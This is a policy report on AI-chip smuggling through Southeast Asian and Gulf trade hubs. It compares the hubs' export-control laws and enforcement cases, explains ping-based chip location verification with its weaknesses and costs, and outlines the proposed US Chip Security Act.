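In the audit on Russia, the inspector general recommended that BIS assess how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary target would encourage officers to rush. The inspector general replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan. A target that counted only completed visits could reward rushing, but BIS could instead set a target for how many serial numbers officers choose themselves and test on working machines.

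## What the hub governments can enforce

How much the hub governments can do about diverted AI servers depends on their own export laws, most of which they wrote to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A Malaysian customs officer can open a crate at the airport without asking anyone, but can keep it only if somebody has broken Malaysian law. An American inspector in Kuala Lumpur needs the Malaysian government's consent to enter a warehouse.

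### Four export laws compared

Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has obliged every state to control the export, re-export, transit and transshipment of goods that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Singapore and Hong Kong had export-control laws by then, but the UAE and Malaysia did not. All four governments publish lists of military and dual-use items, which largely follow those of the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar groups.

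| | Main law | Transit and transshipment | Free zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act, in force since 2003 | Permit for listed goods, but only for a shorter list if they stay briefly in one free zone | Covered |
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010 | Permit for listed goods | Covered |
| UAE | Federal Decree-Law 43 of 2021, which replaced the 2007 law | Permit for listed goods | Covered |
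| Hong Kong | Import and Export Ordinance and its regulations on strategic commodities | Licence for listed goods, but only for a shorter list if they never leave the ship or aircraft | None, because the whole territory is a free port |

The Wassenaar lists have no equivalent of the American entry for AI chips. They cover very fast computers, but the speed limit applies to high-precision arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations and AI developers hardly use. Some AI servers exceed the limit, while newer ones designed for low-precision work may not. A hub's list can therefore cover one AI server and omit another because of a figure that has little to do with their value for AI.

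Each law also has a catch-all clause, which requires a permit for an unlisted item if the exporter knows or suspects that the buyer will use it for a forbidden purpose. In all four places, the forbidden purposes are essentially limited to weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them. A prosecutor would struggle to apply such a clause to a server bound for a Chinese chatbot company.

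None of the four hub governments enforces another country's unilateral controls as such. Hong Kong's government, for example, carries out UN sanctions but not American or European ones. Malaysia has come closest, by adopting one American control as its own.

### Why Singapore charged fraud

In April 2026 a member of parliament asked whether Singapore was investigating breaches of American export controls. The home affairs minister replied that it would "only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026). Sending a server to China without an American licence is not in itself an offence in Singapore. Prosecutors could use Singapore's own export-control act only if they showed that the server needed a Singaporean permit and left without one, or that the exporter knew or suspected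 the server was meant for a weapons programme.

In the Aperia case, fraud is easier to prove than an export-control offence, because any lie to the server makers was a complete offence before the servers left for Malaysia. Fraud also carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, compared with two years for a first offence under the export-control act. That act also allows a fine of up to three times the value of the goods.

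The charge also has a diplomatic advantage. The minister said the case was not directly tied to US export controls (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*), so Singapore can tell China that it is protecting honest commerce. But false statements about the end user also kept such sales out of the American licensing system, so a conviction would punish much the same conduct as enforcing the US controls would.

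Fraud law cannot replace an export control, however, because it applies only when someone lies. A buyer that truthfully names itself as the end user, then decides a year later to sell the servers to China, did not deceive the supplier. A buyer can also argue that the supplier was not deceived if the supplier's own staff knew the real destination, as US prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

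The suspected false declarations in the Megaspeed case concern the servers' destination. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that the servers went through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market, so the police needed records from the countries at both ends of the route. The six people still under investigation have all stayed out of Singapore since the inquiry began in February 2025.

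### Laws adopted under pressure

In February 2007 BIS invited comments on a proposal to create a group of countries called "Destinations of Diversion Concern". It would have chosen them by the volume of goods passing through, the weakness of their export controls and their willingness to help stop diversion. American exporters would have faced extra licence requirements for sales to these countries. BIS named no candidates, but observers widely assumed it meant the UAE, since A. Q. Khan's network had used Dubai as its trading base.

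The UAE adopted its first export-control law that August, and BIS never created the group. The timing suggests the threat worked, although the UAE also had obligations under Resolution 1540 and the Security Council's new sanctions on Iran.

The Khan network had also embarrassed Malaysia, because a Malaysian workshop had made centrifuge parts for it. Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, days before the prime minister, Najib Razak, went to Washington for a nuclear security summit.

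The third change concerned AI chips. In early July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the United States was planning to restrict sales of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand. On 14 July Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or to move them through the country in transit or transshipment. The ministry relied on the catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act, which requires exporters to give 30 days' notice before shipping a suspect item, and said it was considering adding the chips to the regular list.

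That legal basis may be open to challenge. The clause covers unlisted goods that someone knows or suspects are for a restricted activity, which the Act defines mainly in terms of weapons of mass destruction. A company facing charges could argue that computing for a commercial AI developer falls outside the definition. Adding AI chips to the regular list would remove the problem, because prosecutors would then only have to show that the chips met the technical description and had no permit.

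### Whether enforcement followed

A foreign government can check much more easily whether a hub has passed a law than whether its officers enforce it. In 2010 the UAE said it had closed about 40 firms for breaching sanctions on Iran or trading in dual-use goods. The closures hurt the owners, but a free-zone trader can quickly register another company. Sixteen years after its first export-control law, the UAE was still supplying about 5 per cent of Russia's high-priority imports, and outsiders cannot tell how much more it would have supplied without the law.

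Malaysia has produced more visible results. On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspecting the free zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 72 server units containing advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that their paperwork described them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit point. The servers had arrived by air and were bound for another Asian country, which customs did not name. Customs valued them at 52.9 million ringgit (about $12.9 million) and confiscated them because the onward shipment needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act.

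On 15 October officers found 30 more servers in the same free zone. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that this time they were declared as electronic components and were worth 49.5 million ringgit. Each was worth more than twice as much as a server in the June shipment, perhaps because it held newer or more chips. This shipment was also going from one Asian country to another. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs blamed a syndicate that used Malaysia as a transit hub to avoid restrictions on the next leg.

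These seizures show that officers apply the permit rule inside a free zone and to goods only passing through. Before July 2025, they might have had no reason to hold such a shipment. The only action customs announced against a company was calling in the Malaysian firm that had facilitated each shipment to assist the investigation. Customs has not disclosed what led officers to the crates, so it is unclear whether they had a tip or would find similar shipments in routine inspections.

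Customs linked the syndicate to at least five cases worth more than 100 million ringgit (about $25 million) in total. The June and October seizures come to 102.4 million ringgit, so the others were probably small. According to Epoch AI's comparison of trade records, $3 billion in chips may have gone to China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. The syndicate's cases amount to less than 1 per cent of that. This percentage is not a detection rate, because the periods differ and the permit rule may since have reduced the traffic. But Malaysia would have to seize far more to threaten a trade of that size.

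In November 2026 the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that the authorities would examine whether chips brought into or routed through Malaysia had left again, and whether those shipments had complied with domestic law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The review may find re-exports that broke American rules but not Malaysian ones, because Malaysia did not require the special permit before July 2025. It could still help the United States find out where the chips went.

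Malaysia lacks some of the records it needs for such a review. Teoh reports that importers need no licence to bring AI chips into the country and that data centres do not have to tell the government who uses their machines. Suppose companies import 1,000 servers and get permits to export 200. Officials could check that the other 800 are still in the country, but only if they know that 1,000 arrived. Customs declarations may record the arrival of computers without identifying the chips inside.

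On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He told parliament that the country could not enforce the American rules without customer records, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Nvidia and the server makers have many of those records, and BIS should receive more of them through licence applications under its November rule. Malaysia could collect the information itself by requiring importers to register AI servers by serial number, but that would add paperwork for an industry it wants to attract.

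### What the hubs stand to lose

Data centres accounted for 95.8 billion ringgit of the investments that Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, or 43.9 per cent of the total. Teoh puts the 2021 figure at 1.25 billion ringgit, or 0.4 per cent. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in data centres since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. About half of the capacity is thought to serve Chinese customers, so Malaysia does not want to exclude them.

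But the same data centres depend on American chips. In November, bankers told Teoh that they had halted about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia, and expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. YTL Power, whose data-centre business is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value in less than a week as investors worried about its exposure to Megaspeed. Nvidia also requires its cloud partners to collect some customer information and limits Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. A Malaysian operator can therefore lose money by turning Chinese customers away or by relying on them too much.

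Singapore's case rests more on its role as a neutral trading and billing centre. If it enforced American controls, China might ask it to enforce Chinese ones. As a compromise, Singapore expects companies to take foreign export controls into account but refuses to police them itself. In November 2026 Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said Singapore would not condone firms that used the country to breach foreign laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

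Malaysia gave its companies similar advice after the November rule. It planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had formally communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia also asked the United States how the rule applied to data centres that provide services to third parties. That is the most important question for an operator that rents to Chinese developers.

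By early December both governments were trying to negotiate. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, called the restrictions "quite worrying" and said they could affect tens of thousands of workers. He had begun talks with Singapore on a joint response and wanted the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to take a common position. That could make it harder for Washington to pressure one hub at a time. It could also help curb diversion if the members agreed on common permit rules, since smugglers would gain less by moving from Malaysia to Thailand.

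### The dispute over information

On 12 November 2026, Singapore complained that it had tried to investigate the Megaspeed servers and had received little help. The Ministry of Home Affairs said that Super Micro, the American supplier, had given only limited cooperation. Singapore's police and prosecutors raised this with American officials on 7 July 2025 and asked for help in getting the company to cooperate. From September, the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI.

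The ministry also said it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when BIS did its end-use check there. The Commerce Department had been investigating the company since 2024 and Singapore's police since February 2025, so the two governments apparently investigated it separately for about four months before the check.

Singapore had a similar experience with the Super Micro indictment, which concerned an unnamed Southeast Asian company. Three weeks after US prosecutors made the charges public, Singapore's home affairs minister told parliament that American officials had not approached his government about any involvement of Singaporean companies or people.

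Four days after the complaint, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) replied in a joint statement that BIS agents had carried out the June check "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials". They also pointed to 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. This answers the suggestion that Washington had neglected the problem, but the departments did not mention Singapore's requests about Super Micro. Garekar had already asked three American agencies about the complaint for *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (2026). The State Department had nothing to add, the Justice Department referred to its announcement of the Super Micro charges, and the FBI did not respond.

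American officials may have had good reasons to share little. Grand jury evidence is secret, US law restricts the disclosure of export-licence information, and a leak could have warned suspects abroad. Those would be weaker reasons for not asking Super Micro, an American company, to answer the Singapore police directly. But the Justice Department was investigating people at Super Micro for part of this period, and may not have wanted foreign police to question the company.

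Singapore and Malaysia have also given accounts that don't entirely agree. In March 2025 Singapore said it had asked Malaysia for information about the servers in its fraud investigation. In November 2026 Anwar said that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States about Megaspeed. These statements are consistent if Singapore's request was informal or concerned only the Aperia companies. Even so, the two governments had apparently not opened a formal channel for one of the largest cases in the region, though both had publicly promised to cooperate.

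Talks have since resumed at a higher level. On 24 November Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the two countries were working out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", as the journalist Wong Pei Ting reported in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). He did not describe the mechanism, but it could be standing consent for BIS visits at short notice or a routine exchange of serial numbers and shipping records. Either would let Singapore help without making American rules part of its own law. The prime minister also warned that Singapore does not have full information on where the chips end up.

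### The terms for the UAE

The UAE was gaining exemptions while Singapore and Malaysia were facing new licence requirements. In May 2025 it signed an AI cooperation framework with the United States. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

BIS went much further in July 2026. According to its *News and Updates* (2026), it moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists mainly of close American allies, and out of two groups subject to tighter controls. It also approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips and servers in the country without a licence. In return, the UAE reaffirmed its commitments under the framework, which include matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

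BIS justified the new status by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion, but the announcement gave no figures for seizures or prosecutions. The UAE has a broad export-control law, but so do Singapore and Malaysia, and American authorities have long accused traders in the UAE of supplying Iran. The different treatment therefore seems to owe more to the alliance and the investments than to a better enforcement record.

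The exemption covers only approved recipients in the UAE, so a trader in a Dubai free zone does not qualify merely by having a local address, and nobody may use it to send chips on to China. A few large, well-known buyers are also easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones. But these buyers no longer have to apply for a licence, so BIS loses the chance to make a pre-licence check before each sale and would have to discover any diversion of servers after delivery.

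## How a chip's location can be verified

Neither Singapore nor Malaysia knows where all the AI servers that passed through its territory are now. Ping-based location verification could supply some of that information without a visit or a search of customs files. It times a chip's signed reply to a landmark server, a trusted server at a known place, to calculate the maximum distance between them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) proposed the method as an aid to export controls, and a later memo with the same title describes how to build it.

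### The challenge and the reply

Before selling a chip, the manufacturer stores a unique secret key inside it and keeps a matching public key. The chip can sign a message with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from a holder of the secret key. This proof of identity is called attestation. According to IAPS, Nvidia and AMD chips already contain security modules that could probably do this after an update to their built-in software. A registry would record each chip's owner and intended location.

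The check then takes six steps:

1. The computer that houses the chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark. Most AI chips cannot do this themselves, so the computer's central processor (CPU) carries their messages.
2. The landmark sends a random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the CPU sends the signature back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key.
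5. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because network traffic can slow a message but cannot make it beat its physical minimum.
6. The landmark converts that time into a maximum distance, which the operator compares with the location in the registry.

The random number must be new each time. Otherwise the owner could record one reply and have a computer near the landmark repeat it after the chip has gone. The CPU must also be unable to sign for the chip, or the landmark would measure the distance to the CPU instead. The landmark times the reply, so the chip does not need a trustworthy clock.

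These checks work only if the owner lets the landmarks' messages through, because data centres normally block unexpected messages from outside. The exchange reveals which chip replied and how quickly, but nothing about the work the chip is doing.

### From time to distance

Let *T* be the round-trip time, *p* the chip's known processing time and *v* the speed of the signal. The signal spends *T* − *p* travelling, and in that time it covers the distance to the chip at least twice, or more if the cable bends. Twice the distance therefore cannot exceed *v* × (*T* − *p*), which gives

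distance ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so a chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 100 km.

The processing time subtracted has to be the shortest the chip could need. If the operator subtracts 5 milliseconds for a signature that takes only 1, the limit in fibre will be 400 km too short, and a chip could be up to 400 km beyond it and still pass the test. Subtracting nothing is safer, though it makes the limit looser.

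IAPS used real measurements between data centres to show what a landmark in Osaka would record. The round trip to a chip in Tokyo would take about 9.3 milliseconds. At fibre speed, this means the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, and IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China. The round trip to a chip in Shanghai would take about 48.5 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, so the landmark could not rule out China.

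Nothing can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so a limit based on that speed is the most secure. But it extends the limit for the Tokyo chip to about 1,400 km, slightly more than the distance from Osaka to Shanghai, so the chip fails the check even if its reported location is true. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought such failures might occur in more than half of cases.

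### Johor or Shenzhen

Suppose the registry lists a chip at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, about 50 km from a landmark in Singapore. If the fastest round trip between the landmark and the chip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of the landmark at fibre speed, and within 300 km even at the speed of light in a vacuum. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so the chip cannot be there. It could still be in Singapore or on a nearby Indonesian island, because the test locates the chip only to within a region.

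If somebody has moved the chip to Shenzhen, its reply takes at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, or 17 in a vacuum, and no setting on the chip or the network can reduce that to 2. The Chinese island of Hainan is closer to Singapore, at roughly 2,000 km, so the operator might accept only replies that arrive within 10 milliseconds. Even in a vacuum, a signal can travel only 1,500 km and back in that time, so the limit also excludes Hainan, while leaving the Johor data centre plenty of time for ordinary network delays.

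In practice, the reply from Shenzhen might take 40 milliseconds, because cables seldom follow a straight line. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,000 km of the landmark, an area that includes both Shenzhen and Johor. This result would fail to confirm that the chip is in Malaysia but would not show that it is in China, so someone would have to investigate further.

A long delay is poor evidence of a long distance. IAPS gives a round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. In that time, a signal in fibre could travel 35,600 km each way, which is farther than the distance between any two places on Earth. The implementation memo therefore recommends repeating a failed test over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the failures persist.

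### A chip near a border

The method is much weaker where a permitted location is close to a restricted one. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. A landmark in Gdansk could receive a reply from Kaliningrad through fibre 1 millisecond after sending a request, so it can confirm that a chip is in Gdansk only if the reply arrives sooner. The signal's round trip to a chip 10 km away takes just 0.1 milliseconds, but the network equipment, the CPU and the signature add time. If the total is 2 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 200 km away, so it could be in either Gdansk or Kaliningrad.

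Moving the landmark does not help distinguish places that are close together. Wherever it is, its distances to two places 100 km apart can differ by at most 100 km, so the shortest round-trip times can differ by at most 1 millisecond. From Singapore, the shortest round-trip times to Johor and Shenzhen differ by about 25 milliseconds. An uncertainty of slightly more than a millisecond is therefore enough to confuse Gdansk with Kaliningrad, but would hardly affect the Singapore test.

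Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be inside all of their circles. Timing messages between landmarks can tighten the circles by showing how delay relates to distance on local networks. The implementation memo cites one study that located computers in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and another that achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but relatively imprecise.

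For sites near a border, the memo suggests more landmarks, or an antenna that receives authenticated signals from Galileo, the European satellite navigation system.

### Added delay and the secret key

A chip's holder can easily make the chip look farther away by delaying its reply or sending it along a roundabout route. The holder cannot make the chip look nearer in the same way, because the chip cannot sign a random number before receiving it, and the signature cannot travel faster than light. Private networks that disguise an internet address don't make the chip look nearer either, because they usually add delay.

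IAPS and the memo nevertheless differ on how serious a problem added delay is. IAPS cites an experiment in which researchers shifted a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection. The experiment concerned systems that estimate a position from several delays, and those estimates can be wrong if some of the delays are false. A fixed time limit is much harder to fool, because a late reply fails. But if many honest owners' chips also reply late, the operator may start excusing late replies, and a diverted chip can go unnoticed. The protection depends on how strictly the operator applies the limit and how good the honest owners' connections are.

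A holder may be able to make a chip reply faster than usual by using a dedicated line that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. This could defeat a limit calibrated on typical traffic but not one based on the speed of light in a vacuum, so the light-speed limit is worth considering despite its false alarms.

The more serious weakness is that a chip's secret key could be copied. If a computer in Johor had the key from a chip in Shenzhen, it could sign the landmark's number within 2 milliseconds, and the landmark would wrongly record the chip as being in Malaysia. Each chip has its own key, so an attacker who had to extract keys in a laboratory would need to repeat the work for every chip, whereas a software flaw might expose many keys at once. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design the chips' security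 system, which holds these keys, to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which a smuggler would have.

The landmarks also need protection, since an attacker who controlled one could make it report false times. The memo recommends spreading them across many providers and using calculations that still work if some landmarks are compromised. A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method would not detect diversion during shipping or storage.

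### The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's software

Developers have already built a rudimentary location verification system for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that it used rented Google servers as landmarks. The demonstration is good evidence that an existing chip can use such a system without new hardware. It is much weaker evidence that the system would withstand a smuggler with money and time. Establishing that would require testers to attack it.

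In December 2025 Nvidia announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It estimates a chip's location partly from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it also uses telemetry, meaning operating data reported by the servers that hold the chips. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

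The location feature was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, such as the B200. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* explains that these have more attestation features than the two previous generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Ampere (which includes the A100), though Nvidia was examining options for the older chips. Smugglers have already moved some H100s and A100s.

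The Fleet Intelligence software was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI computing. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin.

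Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if all were B200s, they would amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1 per cent of the world supply implied by Epoch AI's figures. Still, this is a far larger trial than the H100 demonstration, and it makes it hard to argue that tracking is technically impossible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored a bill to require it, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

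### Identifying a GPU by its hardware

Tee and Happel propose replacing the secret key with a fingerprint, a pattern of behaviour caused by tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Their program makes the processing units of a GPU race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it, which varies from one GPU to another. The program also takes a random starting number, called a seed, which changes the race, so an attacker cannot reuse an old result. The manufacturer would record each GPU's results for many secret seeds before sale, and a landmark would later request the result for one of those seeds.

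Researchers tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running it ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for a total of 480 runs. They treated eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's records and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. A single run identified the GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, accuracy was 100 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 98.5 to 100). In a separate test of eight GPUs, 16 different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

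The result is promising, but 24 GPUs is a small sample. The interval still allows an error rate of 1.5 per cent, which would mean misidentifying 1,500 of the 100,000 GPUs in Nvidia's programme in every round of checks, and larger numbers of GPUs are harder to tell apart. Tee and Happel also have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and temperature changes, or that an attacker could not simulate the chip.

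Timing is also a difficulty, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the signal's journey. If that time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, the distance limit in fibre would be uncertain by 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. An attacker who found a way to run the program 1 per cent faster could conceal a move of the same distance. For now, a fingerprint could more plausibly help an inspector beside the machine recognise a chip than help a distant landmark locate it.

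### Other ways to check a location

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judges methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. According to Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, only ping-based checks and physical inspections meet all four criteria. The other methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The table adds the methods' main weaknesses, drawn from IAPS, Avellar and Grunewald, and the enforcement cases.

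| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based check | The chip is within a certain distance of a landmark | Depends on the secrecy of the key | Yes |
| Physical inspection | The chip is at an address on the day of the visit | Labour and travel; replicas can fool a careless inspector | Yes |
| GPS | The position that the chip reports, often to within metres | Easy to fake; weak signal indoors | No |
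| Network address | The network through which the chip connects | Easy to disguise | No |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner can deliver the chip by a deadline | Copies, or a chip brought back in time | No |
| Video inspection | What the camera shows | Staged or synthetic video | No |

GPS is far more accurate than timing, but a receiver works out its position from satellite signals that anyone can imitate. In 2013 researchers at the University of Texas used false signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments detecting the change. Satellite signals also often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* A company could use GPS to track its own stock, but a regulator could not rely on it to catch a company that lies about where its chips are.

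Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of mail-in inspections as high, a more favourable view than CSET's. They suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Removing chips is not unusual, since operators in one study of 1,056 GPUs replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. But a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler could bring back a single chip before the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring an established courier, which would make smuggling chips back harder, and frequent requests would make it expensive. CSET's doubts about security still seem justified unless the collecting office tests each chip's key.

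Another approach is to prove that chips remain together. *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, in Semiconductor Engineering, describes systems that regularly check whether their neighbours are still there. By CSET's criteria, such checks are easy to repeat and reveal less about the owner than tracking does. However, their security depends on the same kind of secret keys, and they don't show where the chips are. They could expose a buyer who sold 74 of 130 servers and kept the rest, but not one who moved all 130 to Shenzhen. If the checks were combined with a visit, an inspector who confirmed the location of a few machines could infer where their neighbours were.

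Physical inspections can also find chips that are switched off, but ping-based checks scale better. CSET therefore recommends ping-based checks for routine monitoring and physical inspections to investigate leads. To avoid a conflict of interest, it would have a third party certified by BIS, rather than the chip designers, run the landmarks.

### What the system would cost

Published cost estimates differ mainly because they cover different things. In 2024 IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, assuming at most several dozen landmarks worldwide. Each landmark would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, according to calculations IAPS called extremely tentative. At the top of those ranges, 36 landmarks would cost $810,000 over three years.

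A larger IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is for 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald give the same annual range and add a one-off cost of under $1 million for the chips' built-in software. The first estimate was also under $1 million, but that covered the whole system. The larger network has roughly three to fourteen times as many landmarks, and each costs almost four times as much to run.

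A few dozen landmarks may be enough to show that chips in Brazil or western Europe are not in China. The studies with 80 and 450 landmarks suggest that locating chips more precisely, or checking sites near a border, requires a denser network. Using rented cloud servers as landmarks, as in the H100 demonstration, could reduce the cost. But according to the memo, some cloud companies route traffic through private networks that add delay, so these cheaper landmarks may be less accurate.

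CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Its proposed system also includes servers to collect reports, a third-party operator and physical inspections, so the total would be higher than the cost of the landmarks alone. The landmarks would be cheap compared with the chips. If a network costing $12.5 million a year monitored a million chips, it would cost $12.50 per chip each year, about 0.04 per cent of the price of a $31,000 chip.

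The cost of following up failed checks could matter more. Suppose those million chips are at 1,000 sites. If chips at 5 per cent of the sites repeatedly fail, BIS or its auditors would have to visit 50 sites, which would cost about $225,000 at the earlier estimate of $4,500 a visit. If chips at half the sites fail, as IAPS feared might happen with the vacuum limit, the 500 visits would cost $2.25 million and take more than three export control officers a full year at their recent pace.

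CSET compared the two methods that met its criteria by simulating more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about costs and diversion. In every combination, ping-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. The ranking is therefore robust within the range of assumptions CSET tried, but ping-based checks could still find only a small share of the diverted chips.

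## Proposed tracking laws and the objections to them

Nvidia can drop its new tracking requirement for overseas neoclouds at any time, and the requirement does not bind other chip designers. No American law yet requires anyone to verify where an exported AI chip is. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of verification. The department could accept inspections or company statements instead of tracking, although the press usually describes the act as a tracking bill.

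### What the Chip Security Act requires

Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the bill in the House, filed a detailed version in June as a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment covers AI chips designed or marketed for data centres, and computers containing them. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switches and anything still inside the United States. Its duties apply to companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, but not to those that only manufacture them.

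Covered products sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them to a destination of concern. These destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds. The amendment permits four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic certifications by an American company, its subsidiary or another company Commerce considers reliable that all the chips are accounted for;
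- ping-based location verification, using software or firmware;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might demand pings from a new cloud company in Malaysia and accept a certificate from an American company's data centre in Ireland. A company that certifies its own chips must keep continuous control of them, including during repair and disposal. The audit option is looser, because the amendment does not specify who performs the audit or require a test of working chips. A count of boxes might satisfy it, even though the boxes counted in the Super Micro case allegedly held replicas.

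If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and issue a final rule by the end of the year. A second assessment, on improvements, would be due by the end of 2028. Commerce could then take up to two more years to make any improvements compulsory.

Commerce could also keep a register of each chip's location and current end user, and require anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing the chips to supply the information. The register would contain the names of chip importers, which Malaysia has asked Washington for, but the amendment has no provision for sharing the register with other governments.

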